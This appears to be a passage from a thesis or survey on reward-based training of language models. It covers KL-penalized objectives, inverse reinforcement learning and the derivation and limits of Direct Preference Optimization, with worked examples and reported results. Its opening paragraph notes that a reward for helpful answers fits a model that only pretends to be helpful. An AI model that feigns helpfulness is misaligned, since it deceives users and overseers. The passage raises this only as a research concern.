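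Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) built a safety proposal on this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider how to get useful work from a powerful language model that only predicts what text would appear in the world, by conditioning it carefully. Prompting is one way to condition it, and they list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another. They are uncertain, however, whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF. Even if it is, the reward may not determine the intended condition. A reward for helpful answers is equally consistent with predicting a helpful assistant or one that is pretending to be helpful.

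### Other divergences

Once the target is fixed, there is no special reason to fit it with either direction of the KL divergence. In February 2023, Dongyoung Go and colleagues compared several members of a larger family, the $f$-divergences:

$$D_f(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, and $f(t) = -\log t$ gives the reverse. Korbak summarizes their finding as a difference in how the two directions trade alignment against diversity.

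The gradients could explain such a difference. With $t = p(y)/\pi(y)$, gradient descent on $D_f$ weights each sampled text by $t f'(t) - f(t)$. This weight is $t$ for the forward divergence and $\log t$ for the reverse, up to a constant that has no effect on average. If the policy produces a text a hundred times too rarely, the forward weight is 100 and the reverse weight is 4.6. If it produces a text a hundred times too often, the weights are 0.01 and −4.6. So the forward divergence strongly raises the probability of texts that the policy produces too rarely, which favors diversity, and the reverse divergence does more to lower the probability of texts that the target makes unlikely.

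### Later uses

In 2023, in work that the thesis includes, Korbak and others also built the condition into pretraining. They scored the training text automatically, put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each passage, and supplied the "good" marker at generation time. By Bayes's theorem, the model approximates the distribution of web text conditioned on a good score, without any reinforcement learning. On a test of leaking personal information, a model trained this way from the start had an average misalignment score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that received the feedback only in the second half of training. They also tried fine-tuning with KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but left it out of the comparison because the results were not competitive.

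More recent work follows the suggestion to sample from the posterior without changing any weights. This is useful because companies offer many of the strongest models only through interfaces that do not let outsiders train them with reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues, who cite the Bayesian paper as their starting point, reason that if the optimal policy is a posterior, any method for sampling from posteriors can replace training. Their method, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, copies promising attempts with the help of a value network. Unlike earlier versions used to steer text generation, including those of Zhao and colleagues in 2024 and Loula and colleagues in 2025, it does not need the model's token probabilities.

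This method selects among completed attempts, so it can legitimately keep the lucky ones, which a policy with a single try cannot do. Hwang and colleagues go further and report the highest-reward attempt out of 15, so their main scores don't represent a typical sample from the posterior. On simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.67 with the method and 0.62 when they kept the best of 15 independent attempts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.60 and 0.53, respectively.

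However, the method lowered GPT-5.1's score on a crafting game from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model was already so good at the game that its attempts varied too little to train the value network well, and that the network then discarded some attempts that would have succeeded. In Bayesian terms, the prior was already close to the posterior, and an inaccurate estimate of the evidence made the result worse.

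## Recovering rewards from policies before 2023

Every method described so far derives a policy from a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain observed behavior, usually an expert's demonstrations, so researchers in that field had a reason to solve for the reward. The logarithmic update in relative entropy policy search already had the algebraic form of DPO's inverted formula, but its inventors knew the reward and didn't need to solve for it.

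Many different rewards can explain a policy that simply maximizes reward. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero explains any behavior. A KL or entropy term removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose a driver takes route A 80% of the time and route B 20% of the time, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the driver's policy solves the KL-penalized problem, A's reward must be higher than B's by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the only unknown is a constant added to both rewards.

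### Taxi routes and an exact partition function

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh look for in a route. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modeled the road network as more than 300,000 segments. They described each route $y$ by 22 features $\phi(y)$, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that the route's reward was a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^\top \phi(y)$.

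Many distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi(y))}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} \exp(\theta^\top \phi(y)),$$

where $x$ gives the origin and destination. This is the exponentiated-reward optimum with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference over routes. They fitted $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of one observed route is $\theta^\top\phi(y) - \log Z_\theta(x)$, and its gradient is the route's features minus the average features under the current model.

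Computing that average requires the partition function. For a fixed destination, let $Z(x)$ now be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all routes from road segment $x$. It satisfies a recursion that runs backward from the destination, and the recursion also gives the probability of turning from $x$ into the next segment $x'$:

$$Z(x) = e^{r(x)} \sum_{x'} Z(x'), \qquad \pi(x' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}\, Z(x')}{Z(x)}.$$

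Taking logarithms of the second equation gives $r(x) = \log \pi(x' \mid x) + \log Z(x) - \log Z(x')$, a formula for the reward in terms of the policy. Ziebart and colleagues did not need it. Their unknowns were the weights $\theta$, so they computed probabilities from the weights and repeated the recursion after each update. To save time, they limited the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

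On 7,403 held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver traveled. The fastest route matched 72.4%, and a model that assigned probabilities separately at each junction matched 77.3%. Ziebart and colleagues also objected that the junction-by-junction model can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, it gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

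This objection depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference picks at random at every junction, a KL-penalized driver would split 50%, 25% and 25% when the routes are equally good. If the reference is uniform over whole routes, the same split implies that the lone route's reward is higher by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A reward recovered this way is therefore defined only relative to a reference policy.

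### Reading the cost off a value function

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoided the repeated recursion by learning the value function first. They used Todorov's version of KL control, with state costs $q(x)$ and known passive dynamics $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their data were an expert's transitions from each state $x_n$ to the next state $y_n$.

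Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$. The expert's policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-v(y)}$, so the negative log-likelihood of the data is, up to a constant,

$$L(v) = \sum_n \Big[ v(y_n) + \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_n)\, e^{-v(y)} \Big].$$

The sum inside the logarithm covers only the states that can come next, not all possible paths. $L$ is also convex in $v$, so a standard optimizer finds the global minimum. Once $v$ is known, the linear Bellman equation gives the cost directly:

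$$q(x) = v(x) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-v(y)}.$$

Substituting the formula for the policy turns this into

$$-q(x) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + v(y) - v(x).$$

The reward for a step is its log-ratio plus a difference of values.

Suppose an observer watches the robot in the three-position corridor without knowing the costs. From the middle, the robot moves to the goal rather than the far end with odds of about 23 to 1. These moves are equally likely under the passive dynamics, so $v$ must be $\log 23.1 = 3.14$ higher at the far end than at the goal. From the far end, the robot moves to the middle rather than staying put with odds of 4.4 to 1, so $v$ must be 1.49 lower in the middle than at the far end. If $v$ is 0 at the goal, it is 3.14 at the far end and 1.65 in the middle. The robot moves from the middle to the goal 95.9% of the time,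 compared with 50% under the passive dynamics, which gives a log-ratio of 0.65. The observer therefore recovers the true cost of a step from the middle, $1.65 - 0.65 = 1$.

The answer is unique because the cost $q$ depends only on the current state. Both moves from the middle must therefore give the same $q$, which determines $v$ up to a constant. If the cost could also depend on the next state, every choice of $v$ would give a cost function consistent with the behavior.

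Dvijotham and Todorov described their algorithm as the first inverse method that avoids solving the original control problem, and showed that the taxi model is the special case with uniform passive dynamics. On a grid world, the taxi model's method gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. On a discretized pendulum, their algorithm recovered the optimal policy almost exactly, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 and 57.21 for two older methods. These comparisons used the exact frequencies of the optimal policy. On a second pendulum task with 12,000 sampled transitions, fitting a separate value for each state worked quite poorly, and good results required a small set of features that adapted to the data.

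Applied to demonstrations of text, this method would reduce to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because it maximizes likelihood and a suitable $v$ can produce any distribution over tokens. One could then calculate a reward from the log-ratio between the fine-tuned and original models, but this would not improve the fine-tuned model. Inverting the formula changes the training only when the data, such as comparisons, provide information about rewards that imitation cannot use directly.

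### Discriminators that contain the policy

A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, studied the case where the generator is a policy, the real data are demonstrations, and one can compute the policy's probability for any path. They built that probability into the discriminator. With $r$ for the negative of their cost, its output for a path $y$ is

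$$D(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}/Z}{e^{r(y)}/Z + \pi(y)} = \sigma\big(r(y) - \log \pi(y) - \log Z\big).$$

For the optimal discriminator, $e^{r(y)}/Z$ equals the probability of $y$ in the demonstrations, whatever the current policy is. When the policy also matches the demonstrations, $r(y) = \log \pi(y) + \log Z$, which is the inverted formula with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference.

Finn and colleagues learned the log of the partition function, $\log Z$, as a single constant, the bias of the discriminator's final layer. They proved that the best value of this constant matches an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and that the whole procedure is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing method for inverse reinforcement learning. A single constant would not be enough with prompts, because each prompt $x$ has its own $Z(x)$.

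The policy still has to be trained with reinforcement learning. The generator's training signal is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $r(y) - \log \pi(y) - \log Z$, so the generator maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus. Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the discriminator. The paper contains no experiments, but it mentions language as a possible application. Finn later co-authored the DPO paper, and Paul Christiano led influential work in 2017 on training policies from human comparisons.

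Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea and found that it learned poorly from whole paths because the estimates were too noisy. Their method, AIRL, applies the discriminator to single actions instead:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{e^{f(x,y)} + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

At the optimum, the learned reward is $f(x,y) = \log \pi_E(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of $y$ under the expert's policy $\pi_E$. Fu and colleagues pointed out that this is also the expert's advantage function. Up to a constant, it equals the log-ratio reward for a uniform reference.

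They considered this a defect. The log-probability is a valid reward for the environment in which the expert acted, but it rewards copying the expert's moves. If the expert goes around a wall on the left and someone later blocks that side, this reward still favors going left. In their terms, it mixes up the expert's goal with the environment's dynamics.

The explanation is a result by Andrew Ng and colleagues from 1999. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, adding $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$ never changes the optimal policy, whatever the function $\Phi$. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish such rewards. Fu and colleagues split $f$ into

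$$f(x,y,x') = g(x) + \gamma h(x') - h(x),$$

so that $h$ could absorb the extra terms. They proved that when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant. As with Dvijotham and Todorov, restricting the reward to the current state removes the ambiguity.

In one test, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run from demonstrations, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the reward from the split version of AIRL scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a transferred imitation policy. On ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL performed about as well as a standard adversarial method that does not recover a reward.

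This defect, which Fu and colleagues worked to remove, matters much less for a language model. Appending a token always has the same effect, so the dynamics never change in a way that would make the reward fail. The defect is harmless when the aim is a good policy for the same task.

### Path consistency

Ofir Nachum and colleagues used the same relation to learn policies from known rewards. Their method, path consistency learning, appeared in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). To derive it with a KL penalty, let action $y$ in state $x$ lead to state $x'$, and let $V(x)$ be the best achievable total of future rewards minus penalties. Without discounting, the one-step optimum is the same as in Sequence Tutor:

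$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + V(x') - V(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving for the reward yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V(x) - V(x').$$

So the reward for any step is the log-ratio reward plus a difference of values. Along a path, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r(x_t,y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_t)} \right] = V(x_1) - V(x_{T+1}).$$

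The consistency equation holds on every path, including ones that the optimal policy would almost never take. Path consistency learning (2017) uses one network for the policy and another for the value function, and minimizes the squared difference between the equation's two sides. It can learn from old data as well as fresh samples because the equation doesn't depend on where the path came from. Its entropy bonus corresponds to a uniform reference policy. A follow-up, Trust-PCL, added relative entropy, the KL term, and derived similar consistencies along any path, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

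For a whole response to a prompt, nothing follows the response, so the last value is zero and the first is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The relation becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

which is the equation that Rafailov and colleagues obtained by rearranging the closed form. In the example with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimal probabilities at $\beta = 1$ are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Their log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding $\log Z = 1.027$ gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

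Applied to single responses, path consistency learning would minimize

$$\frac12 \left( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - V_\phi(x) \right)^2,$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the two networks. If the error is zero for every response, the policy must be optimal, since its probabilities can sum to one only when $V_\phi(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. This is a regression of known rewards on the log-ratio, with a learned value in place of the partition function. It shares two important features with DPO: it trains the policy through its log-ratio, and it does not need samples from the current policy. But it needs a numerical reward for every response. Human comparisons do not provide one, so a developer would first have to fit a reward model.

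### One function for reward and policy

Adversarial methods learn a reward in one loop and a policy in another. Divyansh Garg and colleagues merged the two in *IQ-Learn* (2021), which learns from demonstrations with a single soft Q-function. In this setting $Q(x,y)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. For a policy $\pi$, with $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus, the Bellman equation can therefore be solved for the reward:

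$$r(x,y) = Q(x,y) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[V^\pi(x')\big], \qquad V^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[Q(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Garg and colleagues called the mapping from Q-functions to rewards the inverse soft Bellman operator. They proved that, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function. This let them write the inverse reinforcement learning objective in terms of $Q$ and omit the reward network. The optimal policy is the softmax of $Q$, so $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward.

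Rewards correspond one-to-one with Q-functions, but different rewards can give the same policy. Adding any $f(x)$ to $Q(x,y)$ for every action leaves the softmax policy unchanged but changes the implied reward by $f(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(x')]$. Fu and colleagues had tried to remove this ambiguity. A single response has no next state, so the reward changes only by $f(x)$, which affects neither the optimal policy nor Bradley–Terry preferences.

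### Inverse Preference Learning

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applied Garg's operator to comparisons. Its first version is dated 24 May 2023, five days before the first version of DPO. Both groups worked at Stanford, and the paper does not mention DPO. With dates this close, the order of posting is poor evidence of who had the idea first.

Their data consisted of pairs of short robot movements, with a label for the better one in each pair. Instead of fitting a reward model to the labels, Hejna and Sadigh gave each movement the implied reward

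$$R_Q = \sum_t \Big( Q(x_t,y_t) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x_{t+1}}\big[V(x_{t+1})\big] \Big), \qquad V(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data. The preference loss then trains $Q$ directly.

The method still trains three networks. It alternates between updating $Q$ on the preferences and fitting $V$, and the policy then learns by regression with weights $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$, as in advantage-weighted regression. The preference loss alone gave poor results because nothing limited the implied rewards. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalized the squared rewards, which keeps them near zero and fixes the constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary. In their main experiments they replaced the exponential formula for $V$ with the value update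 from implicit Q-learning, an existing method for fixed datasets, so the version they tested followed the KL-penalized derivation only loosely.

They tested it on eight simulated control tasks, using 100 or 500 real human preference comparisons per task. It outscored a transformer-based method with more than ten times as many parameters on five of them. They also report performance equal to or better than their own reward-model baseline on six tasks, but this counts small deficits as ties. Its average score was higher than the baseline's on only two, and on one hopping task it scored 75 against the baseline's 103. Its clearest advantage was consistency between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. Because the implied reward and the policy both kept changing during training, learning was sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, and results on some tasks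 peaked early.

The derivation comes very close to DPO's. Since $Q(x,y) - V(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the implied reward of a movement with deterministic transitions and no discounting is

$$R_Q = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_t)} + V(x_1) - V(x_{T+1}).$$

Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same $V(x_1)$ and final values of zero, so only the log-ratios affect the predicted preference. Writing $Q$ in terms of the policy would then have given DPO's loss, with no value network and no separate step to extract the policy.

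Hejna and Sadigh did not take that step, and they had little reason to with their robot data. Two recorded movements can begin in different states and stop partway through a task, and future rewards were discounted, so the value terms generally remain. Hejna and Sadigh listed language tasks as future work and wrote that an implicit reward would be more attractive there because reward models for language were so large.

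Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for whole responses instead of single steps. In that setting, there is no next-state value to subtract from the Q-function, so the Q-function is an ordinary reward model and Inverse Preference Learning would still have to train one. DPO parametrizes the reward by the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, so training the reward also trains the policy.

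### Data, learned functions and normalizers

For each method, the table lists the training data, the functions the method fits, and how it handles the partition function or the soft value that plays the same role.

| Method | Data | Learned functions | Normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | demonstrated routes | reward weights | exact recursion at every update |
| Dvijotham and Todorov | demonstrated transitions | value function | exact sum over next states |
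| Finn and colleagues | demonstrated paths and policy samples | reward and policy | one learned constant |
| Fu and colleagues | demonstrated steps and policy samples | reward, shaping function and policy | part of the learned functions |
| Path consistency learning | paths with known rewards | policy and value function | learned value function |
| *IQ-Learn* | demonstrations | soft Q-function | soft value computed from Q |
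| Hejna and Sadigh | comparisons of movements | Q-function, value function and policy | learned value function |
| Rafailov and colleagues | comparisons of responses to one prompt | policy | cancels |

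## How DPO combines the inverted formula with comparison data

Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model with the same logistic loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model. It doesn't need a value network or an estimate of the partition function, because each training example contains two responses to the same prompt.

### From the optimum to a loss

Write $\hat r^*$ for the optimal policy's log-ratio reward, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Taking logarithms of the exponentiated-reward optimum and solving for the reward then gives

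$$r(x,y) = \hat r^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_1) - \hat r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, but the comparisons are known. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, with the log-ratio reward $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and choose the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss is

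$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the three-response example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's log-ratio rewards were −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Neighboring log-ratio rewards still differ by 1, so the policy predicts the same preferences as the true rewards.

Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every log-ratio is zero and the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

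$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The factor in front is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. It is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. A simpler method that raised one log-probability and lowered the other without this factor answered summarization prompts with long strings of the word "when". The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses in the factor, but the main text has them in the right order.

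Each DPO update needs only the probabilities of two recorded texts under two models, the policy and the reference, and the policy generates no text during training. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that PPO has to keep four large models in memory: the policy, the reference, the value function and the reward model.

Other methods from the same period also trained directly on ranked responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, SLiC-HF, which penalizes the model unless the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by a fixed margin, and adds a term for imitating good responses. This loss doesn't contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and doesn't come from solving the KL-penalized problem.

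### One reward from each class

Comparisons cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues group such rewards into equivalence classes. For a single prompt, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (100, 101, 102) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) are in the same class. Their Theorem 1 states that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward.

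To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. The new reward satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = 1,$$

which means that its own partition function is 1. No other member of the class can satisfy this, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies the sum by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which equals 1 only if $f(x) = 0$. In the example, the sum for the third set of rewards is $0.179 + 0.292 + 0.529 = 1$. The terms of the sum are the optimal probabilities themselves.

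A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so its log-ratio reward meets the condition automatically. An ordinary reward model leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined. DPO fixes it at the one value that makes the optimal policy easy to compute, and can still represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. The optimal value of the KL-penalized objective is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is zero for this reward, so the policy's average log-ratio reward equals its KL penalty.

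The theorem requires a positive $\beta$ and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. It guarantees that a suitable policy exists as a function, but not that a particular transformer can represent it or that training will find it.

### Rankings and four-way choices

The same cancellation works for larger sets of responses. For example, Ziegler and colleagues modeled their labelers' four-way choices as a softmax over rewards. Under the inverted formula,

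$$\exp\big(r(x,y)\big) = Z(x)^\beta \left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears in the numerator and in all four terms of the denominator, so it cancels. If $y_b$ is the labeler's choice, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_4 = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} \big(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}\right].$$

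With two responses instead of four, this is the DPO loss. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of one response and left the other three unchanged. The predicted chance that labelers pick that response is 40% with $\beta = 1$ and 26% with $\beta = 0.1$. To represent a reward that is 1 higher than the other three at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must multiply the response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small values of $\beta$ therefore turn modest preferences into very large changes in the policy.

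Rafailov and colleagues give a version for complete rankings that uses the Plackett–Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For four responses, the first factor in their formula is the probability of the four-way choice. This version would suit the rankings labelers made for InstructGPT.

### The experiments of 2023

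Rafailov and colleagues first used a task with a known reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had. A version of GPT-2 continued the openings of movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to rank all six pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons. They then did 22 training runs across several methods and penalty strengths, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

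DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's true scores and DPO had only the comparisons. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must have been optimizing it badly. The results don't include the theoretical optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues had estimated by reweighting samples, so we can't tell from them how close DPO came.

The second test was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). At high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's dropped much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's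 was 26%.

In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when instructed to look for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time otherwise. DPO's advantage was small enough for the wording of the instructions to reverse it. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions that mentioned concision in their main results because GPT-4's judgments then matched people's better overall.

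*Direct Preference Optimization* had no strong PPO model to compare with on dialogue. It tried a publicly available one but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which its DPO training started. Instead, it compared DPO with generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well. The paper tested no models larger than 6 billion parameters.

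### Near-certain preferences

The KL penalty in DPO can lose its effect when one response is always preferred to another, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference implies an infinite difference in reward. This difference outweighs any finite penalty, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however large $\beta$ is.

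People rarely all agree, but a small dataset can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one response, there is a 51% chance that it wins three out of three comparisons. Most preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference for each pair is 100%. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the gap is limited only by early stopping or by the influence of other data on the same network.

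Two-stage RLHF has the same flaw in theory, since a perfectly fitted reward model would also assign infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF works better in practice because reward models are regularized and do not fit their data perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward as an important source of regularization, which DPO removes.

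Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats a random one from a fixed distribution. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. IPO still uses the inverted formula, but trains the policy with a squared loss. Up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

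IPO sets a finite target of one half for the difference in log-ratio rewards. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the first is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 at every $\beta$, while IPO's gives it 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small simulations with three possible outputs. When one output won all its comparisons, DPO converged on it at every $\beta$ they tried. They also report that DPO drives the probability of an output that never wins to zero. Such outputs are common when most responses appear in the data only once. The dataset they print for that experiment compares only the other two outputs, which could not produce this result, so a comparison seems to be missing. They left tests on language models to later work.

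The same paper shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if human preferences do not follow the assumed Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the comparisons best. Both methods then optimize for that reward, which may describe people's preferences poorly.

The closed form also assumes that $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stay fixed during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, relax this by choosing $\beta$ separately for each pair. They use a convenient property of the optimum. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the solution for one value of $\beta$, the solution for $\beta/\lambda$ is

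$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}.$$

This lets them estimate from the current model how it would behave under a slightly different penalty. The estimate is only approximate because they apply the formula token by token. Their method lowers $\beta$ for a pair if a weaker penalty would separate the two responses more clearly, and raises it if a stronger penalty would. It outperformed most other variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks.

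### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses that appear in the comparisons. If people compare only the first two responses in the three-response example, the loss is lowest when the second is 1.63 times as likely as the first, regardless of the third's probability. The probabilities 0.38, 0.62 and 0 minimize the loss, and so do 0.038, 0.062 and 0.90.

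The KL-penalized objective would treat those two policies differently. PPO samples from the current policy, so if the third response came up 90% of the time, the penalty would apply each time. The reward model's estimate for that response may still be wrong, but the penalty limits the damage. DPO never samples from the policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its reference value. Training can even make both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further, and the lost probability goes to texts that no one has judged.

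Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, summarize a proof by Yuda Song and colleagues that, for this reason, methods like DPO need data with broader coverage than online RLHF does. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, try to reduce this requirement. Existing guarantees for DPO require data that cover the responses of every policy that training might produce. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, favoring responses on which they agree. Its guarantee requires coverage of only a single policy. The proof is for the tabular case, where each response has its own adjustable probability, so it doesn't extend directly to large networks.

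### When two stages do better than one

Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optima if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the optimization is exact, and the network can represent the best policy. The result holds for any amount of data. A reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so it can't add any information about what people prefer.

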